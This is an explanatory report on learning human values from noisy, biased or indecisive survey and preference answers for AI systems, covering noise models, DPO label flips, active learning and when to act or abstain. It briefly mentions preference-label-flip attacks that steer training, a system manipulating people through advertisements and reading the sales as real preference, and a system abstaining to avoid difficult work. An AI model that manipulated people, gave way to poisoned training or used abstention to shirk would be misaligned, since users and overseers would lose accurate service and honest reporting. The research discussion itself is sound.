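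*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) considers a model that has to adapt to a new person from a few examples, without retraining. It proves that choices alone aren't enough for the model to do this for every possible person, and that adding response times solves the problem.

The proof uses the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. A person's leaning starts at zero and wanders randomly, but it also drifts towards the better option, and it drifts faster when the difference in value is larger. The person answers when the leaning reaches a boundary on either side. With the boundaries that the paper uses, the chance of each answer is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. If v is the difference in value, the average response time is tanh(v/2)/(2v), which gives the following figures:

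| Difference in value | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time, compared with a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 3 | 95% | 60% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 33% |

Response times are most informative about strong preferences. A person with a difference of 3 and a person with a difference of 6 will almost always give the same answer, but the second person takes only slightly more than half as long. Telling them apart by their choices alone would take hundreds of repetitions. Timing adds very little for close calls. Tom, whose difference is 0.1, would take 99.9% as long as someone with no preference.

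The model also doesn't account for people who answer without trying. Nina may click at once because she has nothing to weigh up, and a system that treats quick answers as a sign of strong preferences would misread her click. Response times are also harder to interpret when people rate chatbot replies, because comparing two long replies takes time even when one is clearly better. A developer would at least have to adjust for the length of the replies and each rater's usual pace, and discard times from raters who were interrupted.

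### Checking both signals against a small retest

Certainty scores and response times are more useful together because they can be wrong about different people. The two measures agree for Sara, who answers quickly and says she is sure, and for Tom, who takes longer and says he is unsure. If Nina answers quickly but says she is unsure, her certainty score shows that her speed shouldn't be taken as a sign of a clear preference. This won't work if she claims to be sure, as some people will if they are embarrassed to have no opinion.

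A developer can find out how far to trust stated certainty or response time by retesting a small sample of questions. If people who say they are 95% sure repeat their answer 90% of the time, and people who say they are 60% sure repeat theirs 70% of the time, the certainty scores help predict which answers are stable. About 60 repeated questions at each level would usually be enough to detect a difference of that size. If both groups repeat their answers equally often, the developer shouldn't use the scores to weight or discard answers. The same check works for fast and slow answers. Retesting doesn't detect bias caused by a question's wording, and a rater misled by the wording may also answer quickly and confidently.

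## Inferring values from unreliable answers

Retests, certainty questions and response times help a researcher judge how far to trust an answer. To infer what a person values, the researcher also has to account for the chance that the answer was a mistake or a guess. One way to do this is with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

### From answers to probabilities

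Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that a respondent prefers patient A, a 40% chance that they prefer patient B and a 20% chance that they have no view. People who have a preference report it correctly 90% of the time, and people with no view answer at random. The respondent says "A". The researcher multiplies each starting probability, or *prior*, by the chance that a respondent of that kind would say "A", and then divides each result by the sum of all three, which is 0.50.

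| The respondent | Prior | Chance of saying "A" | Prior × chance | Probability after "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Prefers B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Has no view | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The answer "A" makes a preference for B look unlikely, but the chance that the person has no view is still 20%. People with no view say "A" 50% of the time, the same rate as respondents in general, so the answer is no evidence about whether this person has a view. Asking again does provide some evidence, as long as the second answer doesn't depend on the first.

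| Answers so far | Prefers A | Prefers B | Has no view |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| "A", "A" | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| "A", "A", "A", "A" | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| "A", "B" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Maya, who switched from A to B, is in the last row. Her switch doubles the chance that she has no view, but there is still a 59% chance that she prefers one of the patients and misreported it once.

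A second "A" is weaker evidence that someone has a view if people remember their first answer and repeat it. Suppose half of all respondents do this, whatever their view. Two "A" answers then leave a 17% chance of no view instead of 13%, and if everyone did it, the second answer would add no information. A switch is still as strong evidence of no view as before, provided that people with and without a view are equally likely to repeat their first answer. If only people with a view repeated themselves, and half of them did, a switch would raise the chance of no view to 58%.

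These results depend heavily on the assumed numbers, and a single retest can't confirm them. The numbers above imply that 24% of people would change their answer, close to the 23% that Jenke and King found, but other explanations fit that finding equally well. Maya's switch proves that she has no view if some people answer at random and the rest never make a mistake, but it can't mean that if everyone has a preference and sometimes misreports it.

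### Choosing a model of the noise

The researcher therefore has to decide how errors arise before interpreting any answers. Four approaches are common.

| Noise model | What it assumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One noise level for all | Everyone is equally consistent when choices are equally close | People who are confused look as if they care less |
| A noise level per person or question | Some people and some questions produce more errors | It needs many answers from each person |
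| Random label flips | A fixed share of answers come out reversed | The share may differ between questions |
| A separate no-view group | Some people answer at random | Single answers don't reveal who they are |

The usual Bradley-Terry formula has one noise level for everyone. A more flexible version multiplies the difference in value by a number β, which is higher for more consistent people:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-β(u_A - u_B)))

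Choices reveal only the product of β and the value difference. A person with a difference of 3 and a β of 1 picks A 95% of the time, as does a person with a difference of 1 and a β of 3. If a developer sets β to 1 for everyone, a respondent who finds the descriptions confusing will seem to care less about the patients than one who finds the descriptions easy to read.

Trade-offs between features are safer to estimate than the strength of someone's values. Suppose a dependent adds 1.0 to a patient's value and each extra year of life adds 0.2, so one dependent is worth five years. If noise shrinks both estimates by half, a dependent is still worth five years. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) relies on this to estimate how much income people would give up for a longer life. The trade-off stays the same only if noise shrinks both estimates by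 the same proportion, which may not happen if people can easily picture a dependent but struggle to judge what an extra year is worth.

Letting the noise vary between people can change the results a lot. Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, modelled people's effort as well as their preferences. They estimate that, for one complex but common type of task, ignoring errors from inattention biases measured risk aversion by 50% for the median person. People's tendency to make an effort also carried over to other settings, so it seems to be partly a personal trait. A researcher with only a few answers per person can start everyone at the group's average noise level and adjust each person's estimate as they give more answers.

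It is also unclear what a person's inconsistency measures. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who picks A 70% of the time values A 0.85 more than B. Jenke and King discuss another possibility, *probability matching*, in which a person who thinks there is a 70% chance that A is better picks A 70% of the time. This is a worse strategy than always picking A, because it is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time instead of 70%. Yet when Jenke and King repeated their vote-splitting experiment in other forms, some of which first checked that people understood the instructions, up to 66% of people mixed their choices. If a respondent answers this way, the 70% measures how confident they are that A is better, and the difference in value could be tiny or enormous.

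AI developers often use a simpler model, in which a random share of labels flip. *ROPO* (2024) works out how this affects direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. If the true chance of preferring a reply is P and a share ε of labels flip, the best-fitting chatbot learns this chance instead:

P + (1 - 2P)ε

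With P at 0.9 and ε at 0.1, it learns 0.82. Flips pull every probability towards one half.

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects for this when the developer knows the flip rate. The correction changes the *loss*, which is the penalty for a bad prediction during training. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it:

corrected loss = [(1 - ε) × loss for the label as given - ε × loss for the reversed label]/(1 - 2ε)

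Suppose the loss for a pair is 0.2 with the right label and 1.7 with the wrong one, and the flip rate ε is 0.1. The corrected loss is 0.0125 when the recorded label is right and 1.8875 when it is wrong. Since 90% of labels are right, the average is (0.9 × 0.0125) + (0.1 × 1.8875) = 0.2, the same as with perfect labels. However, the learned values are less precise. The error that remains after training grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 - 2ε), which is 1.25 for a flip rate of 10% and 5 for a rate of 40%. At 50%, the labels contain no information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real flip rates between 5% and 20%.

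If 20% of people have no view and answer at random, the totals look the same as if 10% of labels had been randomly flipped. But more people lack a view on some questions than on others. Suppose that on each of two questions, 80% of the people with a view favour the first option, but 5% of people have no view on the first question and 60% have none on the second. Measured support will be 78.5% and 62%. If a developer corrects both figures using the average flip rate of about 16%, they become 92% and 68%. Since the true figure among people with a view is 80% on both questions, the correction overstates agreement on the first and understates it on the second.

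Models of random label flips also describe deliberate flips poorly. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers attackers who choose which labels to reverse to steer a system towards behaviour they want. The paper's defence removes or down-weights the pairs that most influence training. This can introduce its own bias, because honest answers can also be unusually influential.

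A model with a separate no-view group can estimate how many people lack a view on each question, but it needs repeated answers from the same people, and even those may not be enough. Lauderdale and co-authors split the variation in people's answers on political issues into three parts: one that follows from their other opinions, one that is stable but specific to the person, and one that changes when researchers ask again. The changing part still mixes measurement error with non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no view.

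### Combining several questions

Noise also hides connections between a person's values. It weakens the correlation between any two measures as follows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

A measure's reliability is the correlation between its results on two separate uses, so a measure without noise has a reliability of 1. Suppose people's concern for equality in taxation has a true correlation of 0.6 with their concern for equality in kidney allocation, and the survey measures each with a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation will be 0.3, and a developer might conclude that these are mostly separate values. Dividing 0.3 by the reliability of 0.5 recovers the true correlation of 0.6. If people repeated some of their answers from memory and this raised the apparent reliability to 0.7, the corrected correlation would be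 only 0.43.

Researchers can also reduce the noise by averaging several questions about the same thing. If each question has reliability r, the average of k questions has this reliability:

kr/(1 + (k - 1)r)

When r is 0.4, the average of five questions has a reliability of 0.77, and the average of ten has 0.87. *The Strength of Issues* (Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder, 2008) averages survey questions this way and argues that stable policy opinions are widespread, at least on broad areas of policy.

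Averaging can't give people a view they lack, and Freeder and colleagues found that even averaged answers were unstable among people who knew little about the candidates' positions. A stable average can also be too general to act on. Someone might lean towards helping the worst-off across ten questions and still have no settled view on how to weigh a dependent against ten years of life. If agreeing always counts in the same direction, a habit of agreeing also makes the average more stable but not more accurate.

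With only two measures of the same thing, a researcher can use one to correct for noise in the other. Suppose the goal is to learn how strongly concern for equality affects people's kidney choices, and half of the variation in each measure of that concern is noise. A simple analysis with one measure finds half of the true effect. The researcher can instead divide the covariance between the choices and one measure by the covariance between the two measures. This recovers the full effect as long as the noise in one measure is unrelated to the noise in the other. If both measures contain the same misleading word, they share an error and the correction is incomplete.

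In *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019) developed techniques for handling measurement error and applied them to repeated surveys of Caltech students. They replicated three classic experiments and found that the results changed substantially once they accounted for this error.

### Why bias is harder to remove than noise

Researchers can detect noise in survey answers because it makes people contradict themselves, but a bias that affects every answer in the same way produces no contradictions. Even when researchers know that answers are distorted, they may not know what the undistorted answers would be.

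In Burone and Leitner's survey about giving up spending for a year of perfect health, for example, people's answers followed the first offer. The group averages lie close to a straight line:

answer = 21% + 0.43 × first offer

Perhaps people are really willing to give up 36%, and the first offer draws their answer 43% of the way towards itself. Or they are willing to give up 21%, and any first offer pushes their answer up. They might also want to give up more when someone proposes more, in which case there is no bias. All three explanations predict the same answer to every first offer, so repeating the survey with more people wouldn't distinguish them. Leaving out the first offer would show whether people then say 21% or 36%, but the researcher would still have to assume that that answer is the true one.

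Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They model a person as a *reward function*, which scores outcomes by how much the person values them, and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, which is compatible with any values given a suitable planner.

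Suppose Sara always chooses patients with dependents. At least three explanations fit all her choices. She may care about dependents and choose well. She may want patients with dependents to lose out, but choose so badly that she always picks the option she likes least. Or she may have no preference and pick these patients by reflex.

Scientists usually handle this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the person's values and planner. Reversing both the values and the planner takes only two minus signs, so the explanation in which Sara always fails is about as simple as the one in which she succeeds. The reflex explanation is among the simplest possible, because it needs only a description of her behaviour. A realistic explanation would have to specify which mistakes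 people make and how large each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that this makes it longer.

The potential harm is large. Whatever a system does, its behaviour, judged by some values that fit everything it has observed, is at least half as bad as the worst possible behaviour.

To get past this result, a researcher needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people value or what counts as a mistake that no amount of observation can supply. People must share some of these, since they often agree that somebody has acted irrationally. A researcher learning values from a survey could assume, for example, that:

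- people choose what they value more often than they choose the opposite;
- certain circumstances, such as the side of the screen, have no bearing on what a person values;
- people make the same kinds of mistakes on value questions as on questions with known answers, where researchers can measure them.

The assumption that people usually choose what they value rules out the absurd explanations of Sara's choices. It doesn't settle the kind of question a survey researcher faces, such as whether a year of perfect health is worth 21% or 36% of someone's spending. That takes more specific assumptions, which are more open to dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that judgments of what is rational vary between cultures, and that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. Asking respondents which of their answers were mistakes would therefore give the researcher another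 set of unreliable answers.

Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and stays in against Bob. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because he has been playing so confidently. Her action is the same either way, but whether she worked from the cards or from Bob's behaviour could show which explanation is right. In a survey, the closest equivalent is to ask people for their reasons, but the choice blindness experiments show that people can sincerely give reasons for choices they never made.

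A system that wrongly separates values from mistakes in people's behaviour can also fail to detect that it is manipulating them. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from the sales that people really like the products.

### Whether a richer noise model is enough

Some researchers would respond by adding detail to the noise model, such as separate settings for each rater and item, until it fits the pattern of errors. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are available, but argue that the kinds of response they identify need different treatment. A random rating of a greeting contains no information about the rater's values, whereas an answer that depends on the wording contains some, as long as the wording stays the same.

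The two sides disagree less than they seem to about people with no view. The Bayesian example is itself a richer noise model, and it effectively gives these people no weight because their answers don't affect the odds between preferring A and preferring B. It uses the probability that someone has no view, so it doesn't have to decide outright whether to exclude them. The same approach works for carelessness. It requires retests, which Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to collect anyway.

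Jenke and King's findings also support using noise models. If people's answers stay partly random however clear the question is, developers can't remove that randomness by improving the survey, so they have to model it. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference for A.

A more detailed model doesn't solve the problem of wording. Suppose 70% of people choose A under one wording and 30% do under another. If equal numbers of people see each wording, a model that ignores wording will estimate an even split, as if nobody had a view. Adding wording to the model lets it estimate the 40-point effect precisely, but someone still has to decide which wording the system should follow.

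The same is true when some raters' answers lean in one direction, which Ghafouri and colleagues think standard noise models are poorly suited to. A richer model could estimate how lenient each rater is and subtract it. But for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann give, the developer can't tell from the ratings alone whether lenient raters are making a mistake or sincerely think the requests are harmless. So a richer model can handle random errors if the developer collects the right data, but it can correct for a bias only after the developer decides what counts as one.

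### Testing the fitted model

A model can fit the answers used to build it and still describe people badly, so developers should hold back some evidence for testing. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that genuine preferences tend to be stable over time, hold up under different wordings and predict what people actually choose. Developers can check a fitted model against each of these criteria.

For retests, the model should predict how often people change their answers as well as what they say. Of the people it gives a 90% chance of saying "A" again, about 90% should do so. A model with one noise level for everyone might get the overall rate of changes right but predict too many changes for people like Sara and too few for people like Nina. No model will predict every answer, because people are inconsistent.

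To test the model on new wordings, the developer fits it to one version of a question and predicts the answers to another. Suppose it correctly predicts 85% of repeated answers when the wording stays the same and 70% when it changes. The gap suggests that the model has partly learned how people react to the original wording. This matters for a chatbot because its users will describe their problems in their own words.

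Of these tests, predicting real choices is the hardest to arrange. A chatbot developer can check whether the model predicts which of two replies a user later uses. In a kidney survey, researchers could let respondents direct a real donation to one of two patient charities. If the predictions fail, the model may be wrong, or the choices may not reflect what people value. A user in a hurry, for example, might pick the shorter reply and regret it later. A model can also pass all of these tests and still share a bias that affects both people's answers and their actions.

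### Comparing people's choices with a language model's

Abdel Haq and colleagues looked for evidence of human values in a language model's answers. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the same choices as a broadly representative sample of 2,907 Americans. Each choice was between two life stories, usually three to five paragraphs long, that differed in income, length of life, work, family and other details. The question was "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" They collected the model's answers before the human results were public, so those results can't have been in its training data.

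| | Another person | GPT-5.4, answering directly | GPT-5.4, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a randomly chosen person | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Same choice when the pair comes up again | 74% | 92% | 94% |

GPT-5.4 thus predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This can happen because the other person may have been guessing or may have unusual tastes. Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that people sometimes follow their true preference and otherwise answer at random. Under this assumption, about 30% of answers must have been random, because people repeated only 74% of their choices four weeks later. After allowing for this, they estimate that in an average pair 80% of people truly prefer one life and 20% prefer the other. Someone who always knew the majority's preference would agree with a random person about 71% of the time, so GPT-5.4's accuracy was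 fairly close to the maximum. They estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answered directly and 92% when it reasoned first, with standard errors of about 12 percentage points.

The estimate of how much people differ depends on the noise model. If about half of the respondents always answered at random and the rest never did, the retest result would be the same, but only about 3% of the people with a view would disagree with the majority in an average pair. This is unlikely, since people typically spent more than two minutes on each choice. The truth could still lie between the two noise models, in which case people's values would be less diverse than the 20% figure suggests.

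When GPT-5.4 answered directly, its answers implied trading income for a longer life or an easier job at rates within 50% of the human figures. When it reasoned first, the rates differed from the human figures by 50% to 150%. People tended to favour the story they read first, while GPT-5.4's direct answers favoured the second story, with a bias about five times as strong as people's.

The agreement shows that a language model can learn a good deal about which lives most Americans would say they prefer, but not that those answers reflect what they value. GPT-5.4 learned from human writing and feedback, so it may have absorbed people's biases along with their values. If people give too little weight to ten extra years because the number is hard to picture, a model that copies this error will still agree with them. Abdel Haq and colleagues accept that they can't yet rule this out. They suggest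 testing language models on problems where people often go wrong but researchers know the best decision. If a model avoided people's errors on those problems, its judgments about life stories would be more credible, although this would again assume that success on one type of problem carries over to another.

Agreement with the majority also doesn't help much in learning what a particular person values. Telling GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children did not meaningfully improve the results, and neither did adding their answers to eight questions about their attitudes.

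Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that a language model's answers could provide priors for Bayesian estimates. This could reduce the number of questions a survey needs, but it would bias the estimates against people with unusual values. Suppose a language model picks patient A. The developer raises the prior for A from 40% to 64% and lowers the prior for B to 16%, leaving a 20% chance that the respondent has no view. If the respondent then says "B", there is only a 47% chance that they prefer B, compared with 72% under the original priors. They would have to say "B" twice for that chance to reach 70%.

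## Deciding whether to ask more, act or hold back

A system that is unsure what someone values can ask another question, but questions take people's time, and tired people give worse answers. So the system needs to choose questions it can learn from, and to recognise when another answer is unlikely to change what it should do.

### Choosing the next question

*Active learning* means choosing each question based on the answers so far. An answer can be hard to predict because the system doesn't know what the person values, or because the person would waver even if the system knew their values. Asking helps much more in the first case, so the obvious approach of asking the question whose answer is hardest to predict can select less useful questions.

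*Expected information gain* separates the two using entropy, a measure of unpredictability. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an answer that is certain in advance has an entropy of 0.

expected information gain = entropy of the predicted answer - average entropy of the answer once the values are known

Suppose a system assigns equal probability to Maya caring mainly about dependents and to her caring mainly about years of life. In question 1, patient A has a dependent and patient B would gain ten more years. In question 2, patient A sometimes helps an elderly neighbour and patient B would gain two more months.

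| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "A" if she cares mainly about dependents | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Chance of "A" if she cares mainly about years of life | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Chance of "A" overall | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the predicted answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy once her values are known | 0.469 bits | 0.993 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0.531 bits | 0.007 bits |

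Beforehand, the possible answers to each question seem equally likely, so a system that picks the question with the most unpredictable answer has no basis for choosing between the two. Yet the first question provides more than 70 times as much information as the second. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) describes choosing the most informative question as looking for the one on which the remaining hypotheses disagree the most.

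Rules other than information gain can choose questions that people can't answer. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, imagine a household robot that has to learn how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely. A popular method tries to rule out as many possibilities as it can, so it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The answer would halve the range, but nobody could see the difference between the two speeds. The researchers prove that this method gives its highest possible score to a question with two identical options, while information gain gives that question a score of zero.

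The researchers compared the two methods with 15 people who judged simulated driving and throwing tasks and 12 who judged a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier, and in the simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour the system learned from those questions. However, the researchers had first asked everyone to rank the relevant features, to encourage consistent answers, so the participants may have been surer of what they wanted than Maya is.

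Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, seem to recommend the opposite, since they argue that near-ties are the most informative pairs to ask about. Their goal is to identify the better chatbot reply in every pair. When one reply is already very likely to be better, learning by how much adds little, so the system should ask about pairs where either reply could still be better. Their algorithms needed fewer answers than existing methods on both real and synthetic data.

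The two approaches conflict only when the person is close to indifferent. Zhao and Jun assume that everyone has a fixed preference in every pair, with no exact ties, so enough answers will always reveal it. Tom is almost undecided, so revealing his preference would take an impractical number of answers, and getting it wrong would matter little to him. Asking more about a near-tie is worthwhile when the system is uncertain about the person's preference, rather than the person being nearly indifferent.

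Careful selection may also bring little benefit in chatbot training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs of replies with pairs chosen by an uncertainty-based method for training small language models on preferences. Choosing pairs this way hardly improved the results and made each training cycle take about 20 times as long, though it sometimes stopped a fragile model from losing its general abilities.

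This result is only weak evidence against information gain, because the study tested a different rule. Its method picked the prompts on which the chatbot's replies were least predictable, then the pairs of replies that the chatbot already rated furthest apart in quality. Other AI models also provided all the labels. Labels from people cost much more, so a developer might accept slower training in return for needing fewer of them. But the study is a good reason to try random questions first.

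### When people's values vary from question to question

Information gain assumes that a person's values stay the same while the system learns them. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when those values change. They simulated people who chose between cases, such as kidney patients, by adding up weighted features. The system asked each person up to 50 questions and then predicted their choices in 1,000 new comparisons. The researchers compared random questions with two kinds of active learning, one of which used information gain.

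They added randomness in two ways. In the first, a person had fixed weights but made errors when comparing the totals, so they often chose wrongly when the totals were close. Choosing questions by information gain still beat choosing them at random, even when the errors were large. In the second, the weights varied, so a person might care a lot about dependents in one question and much less in the next. Here, active learning was no better than random questions at almost every level of variation.

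The first kind of person resembles Sara, who has a settled view but occasionally makes a mistake when answering. The second is closer to the people in Zaller and Feldman's account, who answer from whatever considerations come to mind. If that account is right about most unsure people, active learning will help them least, even though they need it most.

Keswani and colleagues also simulated people who changed their values partway through, for example by dropping every feature except the one they cared about most. With five features and a change after ten questions, information gain was again beating random questions within about ten more questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both kinds of active learning did no better than random questions from then on, and sometimes did worse, because they had chosen earlier questions to suit values the person no longer held.

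These were simulations, and real people may vary in other ways. The researchers suggest giving early answers less weight if people's views are likely to shift during the survey. A developer could also keep some questions random. If a model predicts answers to the chosen questions much better than answers to the random ones, it has probably learned too narrow a picture of the person.

### Asking about cases with uncertain facts

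*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that some decisions reveal more about a person's values when the person doesn't know all the facts. Suppose an official must decide whether to quarantine a traveller. If a perfectly accurate test shows that the traveller is healthy, officials will let the traveller go whatever values they hold. If the traveller has some symptoms and hasn't been tested, the decision depends on how the official weighs public health against personal freedom.

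Laidlaw and Russell assign a loss of c to quarantining a healthy traveller and 1 - c to releasing a sick one. An official who minimizes expected loss will quarantine the traveller when the chance of illness is at least c. If an official switches from release to quarantine at a 25% chance of illness, then c is 0.25, and they consider releasing a sick traveller 0.75/0.25 = 3 times as bad as quarantining a healthy one. If the official always knows whether the traveller is sick, c can't be learned from any number of their decisions.

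The method can also work when people decide imperfectly. For example, an emergency doctor might use only blood pressure and heart rate to decide whether to treat someone for a heart attack. Under some further conditions, an observer can still recover how the doctor weighs a missed heart attack against unnecessary treatment. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't separate values from mistakes, because Laidlaw and Russell also assume that a correct decision is always better than a wrong one and that the doctor's errors take a particular form.

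The official is unsure of a fact, whether the traveller is ill, but knows how bad each mistake would be. Someone unsure of their own values might on Monday quarantine a traveller with a 25% chance of being ill, and on Tuesday release one with a 40% chance, so they wouldn't have a single threshold to find.

The idea is still useful for writing questions. A survey could ask whether a chatbot should explain a drug's lethal dose if 1%, 10% or 50% of the people who ask want to hurt someone. A rater who would refuse from 10% upwards treats helping a dangerous user as about nine times as bad as refusing an innocent one. Answers that switch back and forth between explaining and refusing as the percentage rises suggest that the rater hasn't settled how to weigh the two mistakes.

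### When to act

The system's next step should depend on the stakes as well as the probabilities it assigns to the respondent's possible preferences. In the earlier Bayesian example, the respondent has a 40% chance of preferring A, a 40% chance of preferring B and a 20% chance of having no view. Suppose acting in favour of A has a value of 1 if the respondent prefers A, 0 if they have no view and −10 if they prefer B, perhaps because the action is hard to undo. Holding back has a value of 0.

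expected gain from acting = (chance they prefer A × 1) - (chance they prefer B × 10)

After one "A" answer, the expected value of acting is 0.72 - 0.80 = -0.08, so the system should hold back, even though there is a 72% chance that the person prefers A. After two, it is about 0.86 - 0.11 = 0.75, so the system should act. In general, the system should act when a preference for A is more than ten times as likely as a preference for B. One "A" makes it 9 times as likely, and two make it 81 times. If the penalty for a mistake were 100 instead of 10, the system would need three "A" answers.

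To decide whether to keep asking, the system also needs a value for the respondent's time and effort. Suppose this is 0.15 per question on the same scale. For the third column, we assume that after the next question the system again does whatever is best.

| Answers so far | Expected gain from acting now | Expected gain from asking again, after costs | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | -3.60 | 0.06 | Ask |
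| "A" | -0.08 | 0.42 | Ask again |
| "B" | -7.12 | -0.15 | Hold back |
| "A", "A" | 0.75 | 0.65 | Act |
| "A", "B" | -2.66 | -0.02 | Hold back |

Maya is in the last row. Another question might show that she prefers A after all, but that isn't quite likely enough to justify asking. Asking would be justified if each question cost 0.10.

The system has to look more than one question ahead. At the start, a single question has no value for this decision, because the system would hold back after either answer. A system that considered only the next question would never ask it, even though asking two questions is worthwhile.

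Bıyık and colleagues prove that when the goal is only to gain information, a robot can decide when to stop asking by looking just one question ahead. It should stop as soon as no available question would provide enough information to outweigh the burden of asking it. That rule is easier to apply, but the robot may keep asking about someone's values after it already knows enough to decide what to do.

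The figures in the table also depend on each answer being independent of the last. If half of respondents repeat their first answer from memory, the expected gain from acting after two "A" answers falls from 0.75 to 0.28. Someone also has to make the value judgment that a wrong action is ten times as bad as a right one is good, and the people affected may disagree with it.

### What to do instead of acting

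Holding back often does harm, although the example treats it as harmless. If holding back causes a loss of 0.1 and there is no time for another question, the system should act after one "A", because an expected loss of 0.08 is smaller than a certain loss of 0.1. Holding back does harm when an opportunity expires or damage is already under way. A donated kidney, for example, stays usable for only a day or so. If a system declines to choose until it is sure, neither patient gets the kidney, which is worse than giving it to either of them, so the system needs another way to choose.

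One option is to return the choice to the person, which works best when they can still learn something. When Keswani and colleagues interviewed twenty people about kidney patients, four wanted more information and said it might change their initial judgment. While explaining their reasoning, another four changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. A system could give such people the missing facts, or time to think, before asking them to decide. Returning the choice does little for Nina, who has no view.

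Asking people is also not always practical. Freedman and colleagues point out that a driverless car may have only a split second to decide whom to hit. Other decisions, such as which advertisement to show, are too small to ask someone about each one, although together they can matter a great deal morally. In such cases, people can decide on a policy in advance for the system to apply.

A default rule, such as giving the kidney to whoever has waited longer, is quick and easy to check. But every default favours someone, so the developer should choose and publish the rule before seeing the answers.

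The last option is a lottery, which doesn't require the system to invent a reason for preferring one patient. It also avoids turning a slight preference into a rule without exceptions. If a system followed the 53% majority for patient A in 1,000 similar cases, patients like B would never get a kidney. They would get about 500 kidneys under an even lottery and about 470 under a lottery weighted by the votes.

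A lottery ignores weak preferences, and most of the people who flipped a coin in the pilot study for *Indecision Modeling* apparently had a weak preference. Someone's choice to flip a coin is a reason to decide by lottery only if they made it because they think chance is fair.

For kidney allocation, a published default or a lottery seems the best fallback, because patients can't wait for every respondent to decide. A personal assistant should usually leave the choice to its user, because the user bears the consequences and can often take more time.

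### How language models handle indecision

A system can hold back only if it recognises when it should. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) compared how people and nine language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered questions about which patient should get a kidney. Across 14 pairs of patients, about 17% of people's answers went against the majority's choice. For the eight models with published figures, the share was between 0.2% and 6%, although the researchers asked each model every question 60 times.

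A crowd's answers vary more than one model's because its members have different values. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a single deployed model may advise everyone, so it matters whether its answers reflect how much people disagree. The models usually agreed with people when people agreed with each other, but on contested pairs, most models often favoured the patient most people had not chosen.

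The models also rarely chose to flip a coin, whereas people often did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin flip more often than the other models, but still much less often than people. The researchers tried replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information", but the models still rarely chose the undecided option. Newer models may behave differently.

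The researchers took four open models that never flipped a coin and trained them on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The most accurate one then predicted 66% of people's remaining decisions, up from 45%, about as good as a small neural network trained on the same data. The models also began to flip coins, but often on the wrong questions. More than 60% of their coin flips were on questions where the person had chosen a patient, and they failed to flip a coin on more than 75% of the questions where the person had.

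Some of those misses are unavoidable. If people unpredictably flip a coin on 30% of questions, a model that does the same will put 70% of its coin flips on questions where the person made a choice. So the models may have placed their coin flips little better than chance, or come close to the best possible result. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions again and see how often they flip a coin on the same ones.

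Dickerson and colleagues worry that a model that always recommends one patient will lead people to feel surer than they should. They recommend showing several reasonable options along with how often people choose each, and recording when the system abstains so that someone can review those cases. Without such a review, developers won't notice if the system never abstains or abstains to avoid difficult work.

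### Whose views filtering removes

A developer can make a system look more certain by removing unsure people from the data. Suppose 45 of 100 respondents firmly prefer A, 15 firmly prefer B and 40 are unsure. If the developer removes the unsure group, 75% of the remaining respondents prefer A, and a system that requires a clear majority will act, even though fewer than half of the original respondents firmly prefer A.

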